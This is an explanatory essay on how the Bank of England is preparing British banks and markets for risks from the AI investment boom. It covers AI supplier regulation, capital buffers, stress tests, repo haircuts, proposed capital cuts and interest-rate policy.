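The economic argument for binding rules is that a supplier bears only part of the cost of its failures. If an outage costs a cloud company £50 million and everyone else £1 billion, the company has too little reason to pay for better protection. A single bank has little power to demand that protection and cannot tell how many other banks depend on the same company. Regulators can see more of the system and impose the same requirements on every important supplier.

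Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, has expressed some support for going further. In a 2024 speech, she said that direct requirements on model providers "might be necessary", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*. More recently, she questioned whether the current framework is adequate for AI agents, according to GRIP's *Bank of England calls for agentic AI regulation*.

Breeden nevertheless rejected the committee's "wait and see" charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Financial firms are already responsible for the systems they use, whoever supplies them. The industry told the Bank that existing rules did not prevent safe adoption and that it wanted practical guidance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The regulators are consulting until 26 February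 2027 on guidance that explains how existing requirements apply to cyber security and adds no new rules, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

The speed at which models change is a better argument against new rules than the industry's own preference. If a leading model lasts three or four months, as Bailey has said, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive six to eight models late. This is a strong objection to detailed rules on how to build or test a model, but a much weaker one to rules on results, such as how quickly a supplier must restore its service or report a serious incident. Rules on results would make sense whichever model the supplier used, and regulators don't need to wait for better model tests to set them.

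### When an outage meets expensive shares

The four designated cloud companies belong to groups that are also spending and borrowing heavily to build data centres. A long outage at one of them could therefore stop banks from working and push down its parent group's shares and bonds on the same day. A hedge fund might face a margin call on its technology shares while its bank was unable to send the money.

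A fall in share prices could also disrupt AI suppliers. If an AI developer ran out of money, financial firms that had built its model into their systems would have to replace it quickly. A supplier that survived might save money by cutting staff who keep its service secure.

The AI industry could also lose public trust after an incident, for example if an agent's mistake froze customers' accounts for several days. Bailey regards that trust as a condition for the industry's returns.

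Markets have shown little sign of this so far. OpenAI's incident in Australia became public in September, but the S&P 500 still set a record in October. Investors may expect some attacks to increase AI sales, because companies would need better models to defend themselves. A failure that kept millions of people from their money would test investors' confidence more than a breach that most investors only read about.

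## What being prepared means in practice

The Bank of England can prepare British banks and markets to cope with losses, though it does not set share prices and cannot tell American companies how much to borrow for data centres. It can require banks to have more capital, test them against imagined crises, lend cash in an emergency and change how investors borrow against gilts.

### The buffer that banks can use up

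A bank's capital is money it does not have to pay back, mostly from shareholders and past profits. If a bank funds £100 of loans with £95 of deposits and £5 of capital, it can lose up to £5 on the loans without owing more than it owns. The bank has already lent the capital out, so it is not a reserve of cash.

Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. A £100 mortgage might count as £20, and a £100 loan to a heavily indebted company as £150.

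The countercyclical capital buffer is the part of a bank's capital requirement that the FPC can raise when risks build up and release in a downturn. In November the FPC kept it at its neutral rate of 2 per cent, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in Britain, the buffer is £2 billion.

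Suppose this bank has exactly the £13 billion of capital it needs, including the buffer, and then loses £2 billion. If the FPC leaves the buffer in place, the bank has £11 billion and is £2 billion short. To get back to 13 per cent just by lending less, it would have to shrink its risk-weighted assets to about £85 billion, and many sound borrowers would lose their loans. If the FPC cuts the buffer to zero, the requirement drops to £11 billion and the bank can go on lending as before.

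The FPC cut the buffer from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The buffer did not reach 2 per cent until July 2023, so banks had time to rebuild their capital.

A release would free less capital for banks that lend abroad, because each bank's buffer is an average of the rates in the countries where it lends. A bank with half its loans abroad would get only £1 billion from the FPC's decision, rather than £2 billion. The released capital can also absorb losses only once. If a second shock arrived before the bank had earned enough to replace it, the FPC would have nothing left to release.

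Banks also have other buffers, which they are reluctant to use. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), a review of bank capital published in July, explains that banks drawing on their buffers face automatic limits on payments such as dividends. Banks may also fear having to rebuild the buffers quickly. Many therefore keep extra capital on top of the requirement, and in a crisis they may cut lending to protect it.

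At the Bank's July press conference, Breeden said buffers made up half of the capital requirement and were not working as intended if banks treated them as a higher minimum. The Bank wants to replace them with a single buffer that regulators can release, but this needs international agreement. In the meantime, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) plans to make another buffer releasable, the one for banks whose failure would badly damage the British economy.

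### What the bank stress tests cover

In a stress test, the Bank describes a severe recession and works out with the banks how much capital each would lose. Suppose a bank starts with £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14 per cent. It loses £4 billion of capital, and its remaining loans become riskier, which raises its risk-weighted assets to £110 billion. Its ratio falls to about 9 per cent, so it passes if the pass mark, known as the hurdle rate, is 7 per cent.

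In December 2025 the Bank of England published the results of its latest full test, which covered the seven largest British banks and building societies. In the scenario, UK house prices fell by 28 per cent and Bank Rate rose to 8 per cent. None of the seven had to raise more capital. The Bank concluded that the banking system could continue to support the economy even if conditions were much worse than expected.

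The test is good evidence that banks could survive heavy losses on mortgages and business loans. It is weaker evidence that they could survive losses tied to AI, because it started from the banks' balance sheets at the end of 2024, before most of the recent borrowing for data centres.

The next test starts in the first quarter of 2027. Business Quarter reports that the FPC will consider its proposed cuts in capital requirements when it sets the hurdle rates. If those rates fall, a bank could pass in 2027 with less capital than it would have needed in 2025. In that case, the lowest capital ratio each bank reaches in the test will be more informative than the number of banks that pass.

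### Testing private credit

The bank test does not cover the funds that provide private credit, so the Bank is running a separate exercise with 46 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and managers of private funds. The exercise is voluntary and does not test whether any one firm would survive. The Bank wants to know what the firms would do in a crisis and how those decisions would affect the other firms and British companies.

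The scenario in the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) begins with a breakdown in world trade, expensive energy and a shortage of computer components. The S&P 500 falls by around 35 per cent in the first year, and shares in British technology companies lose half their value within two years. UK GDP drops by 4 per cent, while inflation and Bank Rate both reach 7 per cent. The riskiest British borrowers pay about 18 per cent on new debt, roughly what CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded.

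The firms answer in two rounds. In the first, each says what it would sell, lend or stop lending. The Bank adds up the answers and shows the firms the overall result, and in the second round they can change their plans. For example, if ten funds each plan to raise £1 billion by selling loans to the other nine, each plan looks sensible alone, but the combined answers show that none of them is planning to buy. The Bank's first exercise of this kind, completed in 2024, found that some investors expected to borrow more in a crisis than their banks were willing to lend.

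AI does badly in the new scenario mainly because energy is expensive and hardware is scarce. Demand for technology also weakens, but a shortage of components could support the resale value of existing chips. The exercise therefore tests a severe recession in which AI disappoints, but not the collapse in demand for computing that would hurt data-centre lenders most.

The firms' answers are also predictions about their own behaviour. A fund manager who says in a calm month that the fund would buy cheap loans during a panic may not buy them when investors are asking for their money back. The Bank of England planned to publish interim findings late in 2026 and a final report in 2027.

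### Lending cash in an emergency

Capital absorbs losses, but a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash if depositors and lenders all want their money at once. The Bank of England can then lend to it against assets that are slow to sell. For example, a bank might hand over £100 million of mortgages and borrow £75 million. If the borrower fails to repay, the Bank of England can sell the mortgages, and the £25 million difference protects it against a fall in their value.

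Such a loan helps a sound bank that is short of cash, but it does not replace lost capital, because the bank has to repay it.

Other investors can need cash just as urgently. In September 2022, gilt yields rose suddenly and many pension funds faced demands for more security on their borrowing. They sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed yields higher and led to more demands. The Bank stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 working days.

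In January 2025 the Bank of England opened a facility through which it can lend to pension funds and insurers. A pension fund that owns £100 million of gilts and needs £20 million by tomorrow could borrow against the gilts instead of selling them. The Bank decides when to switch the facility on, and reserves it for severe trouble in the gilt market.

Hedge funds and private credit funds cannot use this facility. They rely on banks to pass on some of the cash that the Bank of England lends, but frightened banks might keep it. Much AI debt is in dollars, which the Bank of England cannot create. It can lend dollars to British banks, but it gets those dollars through an arrangement with the US Federal Reserve.

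If investors expect the central bank to rescue them, they may borrow more. The Bank can limit this by charging for its loans, requiring good collateral and making investors prepare for trouble.

### Borrowing against gilts

Hedge funds pay for many of their gilts through repo, or repurchase agreements. A fund sells gilts to a bank for cash and promises to buy them back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. In effect, the bank has made a short-term loan secured on the gilts. If the bank refuses to renew the loan, the fund has to find another lender or sell the gilts.

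The haircut is the difference between the value of the gilts and the size of the loan. With a haircut of 2 per cent, a fund that buys £100 million of gilts must put in £2 million of its own money. At 4 per cent, the same £2 million supports only £50 million of gilts. With no haircut, the fund can in principle keep buying gilts without putting in any more money. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, told MPs that this allowed "arbitrary leverage".

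The Bank is considering minimum haircuts and wider use of central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and collects security from both. If one fails, the clearing house meets that party's obligations to the other. But clearing houses ask for more security when markets swing, which can leave a fund short of cash.

Both reforms would make it more expensive for hedge funds to own gilts. If the funds bought fewer, the government might have to pay a little more to borrow. Introducing the reforms suddenly could also force the sales the Bank wants to prevent. Bailey said in July that responses to the Bank's ideas had been mixed and that it had yet to settle on a solution.

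Even successful repo reform would not limit leverage in equity markets, because a minimum haircut on gilts would not apply to prime brokers' loans against shares. The PRA can press British banks to demand more security from funds that own AI shares, but a fund that finds the terms too strict can seek a loan from a bank in New York.

### Why lower capital requirements now?

While the FPC was warning of greater risks, it was completing a review that would reduce how much capital banks need. Most of the changes are still proposals.

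| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FPC's benchmark for the banking system as a whole | About 14% | About 13%, since December 2025 |
| Average requirement for large domestic banks | 13.6% | 13%, proposed in November 2026 |
| Minimum leverage ratio | 3.25% | 3%, plus a releasable buffer of 0.25%, proposed in July 2026 |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | 2% | 2% |

The first two rows refer to Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio compares capital with a bank's total exposures, safe or risky. It offers protection if a bank or its regulator has judged a loan safer than it is.

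A bank has to meet both a risk-weighted requirement and a leverage requirement, so the higher of the two determines how much capital it needs. Suppose it has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets and £320 billion of total exposures. A risk-weighted requirement of 13 per cent is £13 billion, while a leverage requirement of 4.3 per cent is almost £13.8 billion. Lowering only the risk-weighted requirement would not free any capital.

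The July proposals are meant to correct a side effect of a 2019 decision. The FPC raised the neutral rate of the countercyclical buffer from 1 to 2 per cent and lowered other risk-weighted requirements to compensate. This also raised the matching buffer in the leverage rules, which is set at 35 per cent of the main one, but nobody made an offsetting cut there. For the bank with £320 billion of exposures, the extra 0.35 percentage points came to about £1.1 billion. The change weighed most on banks with many low-risk British mortgages.

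The November proposal would reduce an extra requirement for banks that concentrate their lending in one country. Recent stress tests did not show that these banks were necessarily more exposed to a downturn, Business Quarter reports. Across all major UK banks, the cut would average about 0.3 percentage points. Together with the leverage changes, it would lower the requirements that actually constrain banks by about 0.5 percentage points in normal times, according to Business Quarter.

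For a domestic bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a drop from 13.6 to 13 per cent frees £600 million of capital. At 13 per cent, that could support another £4.6 billion of risk-weighted assets, or about £9 billion of loans that count at half their value. The Bank estimates that the whole package could create £175 billion of lending capacity, but banks could pay the freed capital to shareholders instead.

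Reuters reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had called for bolder action a few weeks earlier, and that the banking lobby group UK Finance had proposed reforms it said would free about £250 billion. The FPC supports the government's economic policy only as far as its duty to reduce risks allows, and it refused to go further. "Reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability," it said, as quoted in Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). According to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the Bank reasoned that markets could lose confidence in a weaker bank more quickly after losses, which would raise borrowing costs for everyone else.

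### The challenge from journalists and MPs

At the July press conference, Martin Arnold of the Financial Times asked whether regulators should raise capital requirements in good times and lower them in bad ones. "Why are you cutting capital requirements now?" he said, according to the Bank of England's transcript. Ben Martin of The Times asked whether the Bank was sowing the seeds of another crisis.

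Bailey replied that market leverage was growing but that banks had come through Covid, the war in Ukraine and that year's energy shock without any doubt about their strength. He saw no case for demanding more capital. Breeden added that British households and companies did not have unusually high debts.

A week later, MPs on the Treasury Committee, which questions the Bank but cannot overrule it, pressed Bailey on capital requirements. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) for 14 July records that John Glen passed on banks' complaints that they had to hold much more capital than their American competitors. Randall Kroszner, another external member of the FPC, said differences in accounting made such comparisons difficult. Chris Coghlan reminded Bailey that banks had also argued for lower requirements before 2008. Bailey said this history influenced him a lot, and that a banking system's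 recovery was no reason to relax its standards.

He also rejected what he calls the "lump of capital" argument, the idea that banks have a fixed amount of capital and can lend more only if regulators require less. A profitable bank can add to its capital by keeping some of its earnings, and then lend more. British banks now earn more than investors require, and their shares trade on average at about 1.7 times the banks' net assets.

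This is a good reply to banks that want further cuts, but it also weakens the case for the cuts the Bank has proposed. Its July review found that capital had not materially held back lending overall. Financial News reports that, under the existing requirements, new lending to households and businesses in the third quarter of 2026 was 9 per cent higher than a year earlier. Major banks returned £9.2 billion to shareholders in the same quarter. The Bank expects its cuts to help mainly by making borrowing slightly cheaper. But much of the freed capital may go to shareholders, since Bailey said it would be wrong to cap payments to them in normal times.

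The danger from at least the November proposal is also limited. The banks that would gain most from it lend mostly to British households and companies, and are less involved than the international banks in financing hedge funds. A cut of 0.6 percentage points is also small compared with the losses in a severe stress test.

The leverage proposals deserve more suspicion. Repo loans secured on gilts have low risk weights, so the leverage ratio is often the main limit on how much of this business a bank can do. Blyth told the committee that the FPC agreed unanimously on correcting the problem for domestic banks. But the package would also slightly lower requirements for some other institutions, which could then provide more leverage to markets. Kroszner thought the overall change of about 0.2 percentage points was too small to matter, and he and Bailey preferred to tackle market leverage through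 rules such as haircuts. That would be convincing if the haircuts came first. If banks get the easier leverage rules while the Bank is still debating haircuts, it will have loosened a limit on hedge fund borrowing in the meantime.

The FPC could have offset some of this by raising the countercyclical buffer, but that would have made British mortgages and business loans more expensive to protect against risks that come largely from American shares and foreign funds. Keeping the buffer at 2 per cent is reasonable while British borrowers have moderate debts, though it is harder to reconcile with the FPC's own judgement that several risks have become more likely to occur together.

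### What the Bank cannot reach

The Bank can ask a British bank how much it has lent to an American hedge fund, but it cannot order the fund to reveal what it owes to banks elsewhere. It can set capital requirements for a British insurer, but not for the foreign company that guarantees a bond the insurer owns. If a private credit fund in New York lends a Canadian pension fund's money to a data centre in Texas, the Bank may know nothing about the loan until a default affects markets in London.

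Suppose regulators in five countries each find that their own banks have lent £2 billion to the same fund. None is alarmed until they compare figures and discover that the fund owes £10 billion. The FSB is a place where they can agree on what data to collect and how to share it. The Bank intends to give the FSB the combined findings of the private markets exercise.

International cooperation also makes national rules harder to avoid. A minimum haircut in London would do little if hedge funds could get the same loan without one in Paris or New York.

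The FSB cannot impose rules, so closing these gaps depends on governments. Countries with large financial industries may be reluctant to impose costs on their own firms before others do. Even the Bank's plan for a single capital buffer has to wait for other countries, and Bailey wants them to finish introducing the current international standards, known as Basel 3.1, before they take it up.

### Interest rates and asset booms

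Some economists think central banks should raise interest rates to restrain a boom, a policy known as leaning against the wind. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for everyone, including funds that bank regulators cannot reach. Jeremy Stein, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2013 that monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks".

Supporters also argue that if central banks cut rates after every crash but never raise them during a boom, investors learn to expect help with their losses while keeping their gains. A small increase early on might discourage some borrowing and make the eventual fall less damaging.

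The main objection is that an interest rate affects the whole economy. An investor who expects AI shares to rise by 30 per cent will hardly be put off by a loan rate of 5 per cent instead of 4, but a builder or a family with a mortgage may be. In August 1929 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised its lending rate from 5 to 6 per cent, largely to restrain speculation. Shares kept rising for several weeks before the crash, while the American economy was already starting to weaken.

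In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2017), Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, found that higher interest rates might make a crisis slightly less likely but would also raise unemployment, leaving the economy weaker if a crisis came anyway. He estimated that the costs were much larger than the benefits. Sweden had raised rates in 2010 and 2011, partly because of worries about household debt. Inflation then fell well below target, and the central bank had to cut them.

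Svensson's result depends on how much a rate increase reduces the risk and cost of a crisis, which is very hard to measure. Even a small reduction in the probability of a crisis as bad as 2008 could be worth a lot. The case for raising rates to restrain a boom is strongest when the boom depends on domestic borrowing and regulators have no better tool.

Neither condition holds for Britain, because the AI boom is mostly American and financed largely in dollars. Raising Bank Rate would have little effect on AI share prices but would increase costs for British households and companies. The Federal Reserve has far more influence over AI borrowing, though raising its rates would also face the objection that it would harm the rest of the US economy.

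The Bank raised its rate to 4 per cent in November, when energy was pushing up prices. Market participants who met members of the Monetary Policy Committee on 18 November said resilient British growth had supported the increase, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Group Weighs Energy Shock and Financial Risks* (2026). The higher rate may slightly discourage borrowing to buy shares in Britain, but the committee would need a separate reason for any further rise in response to AI.
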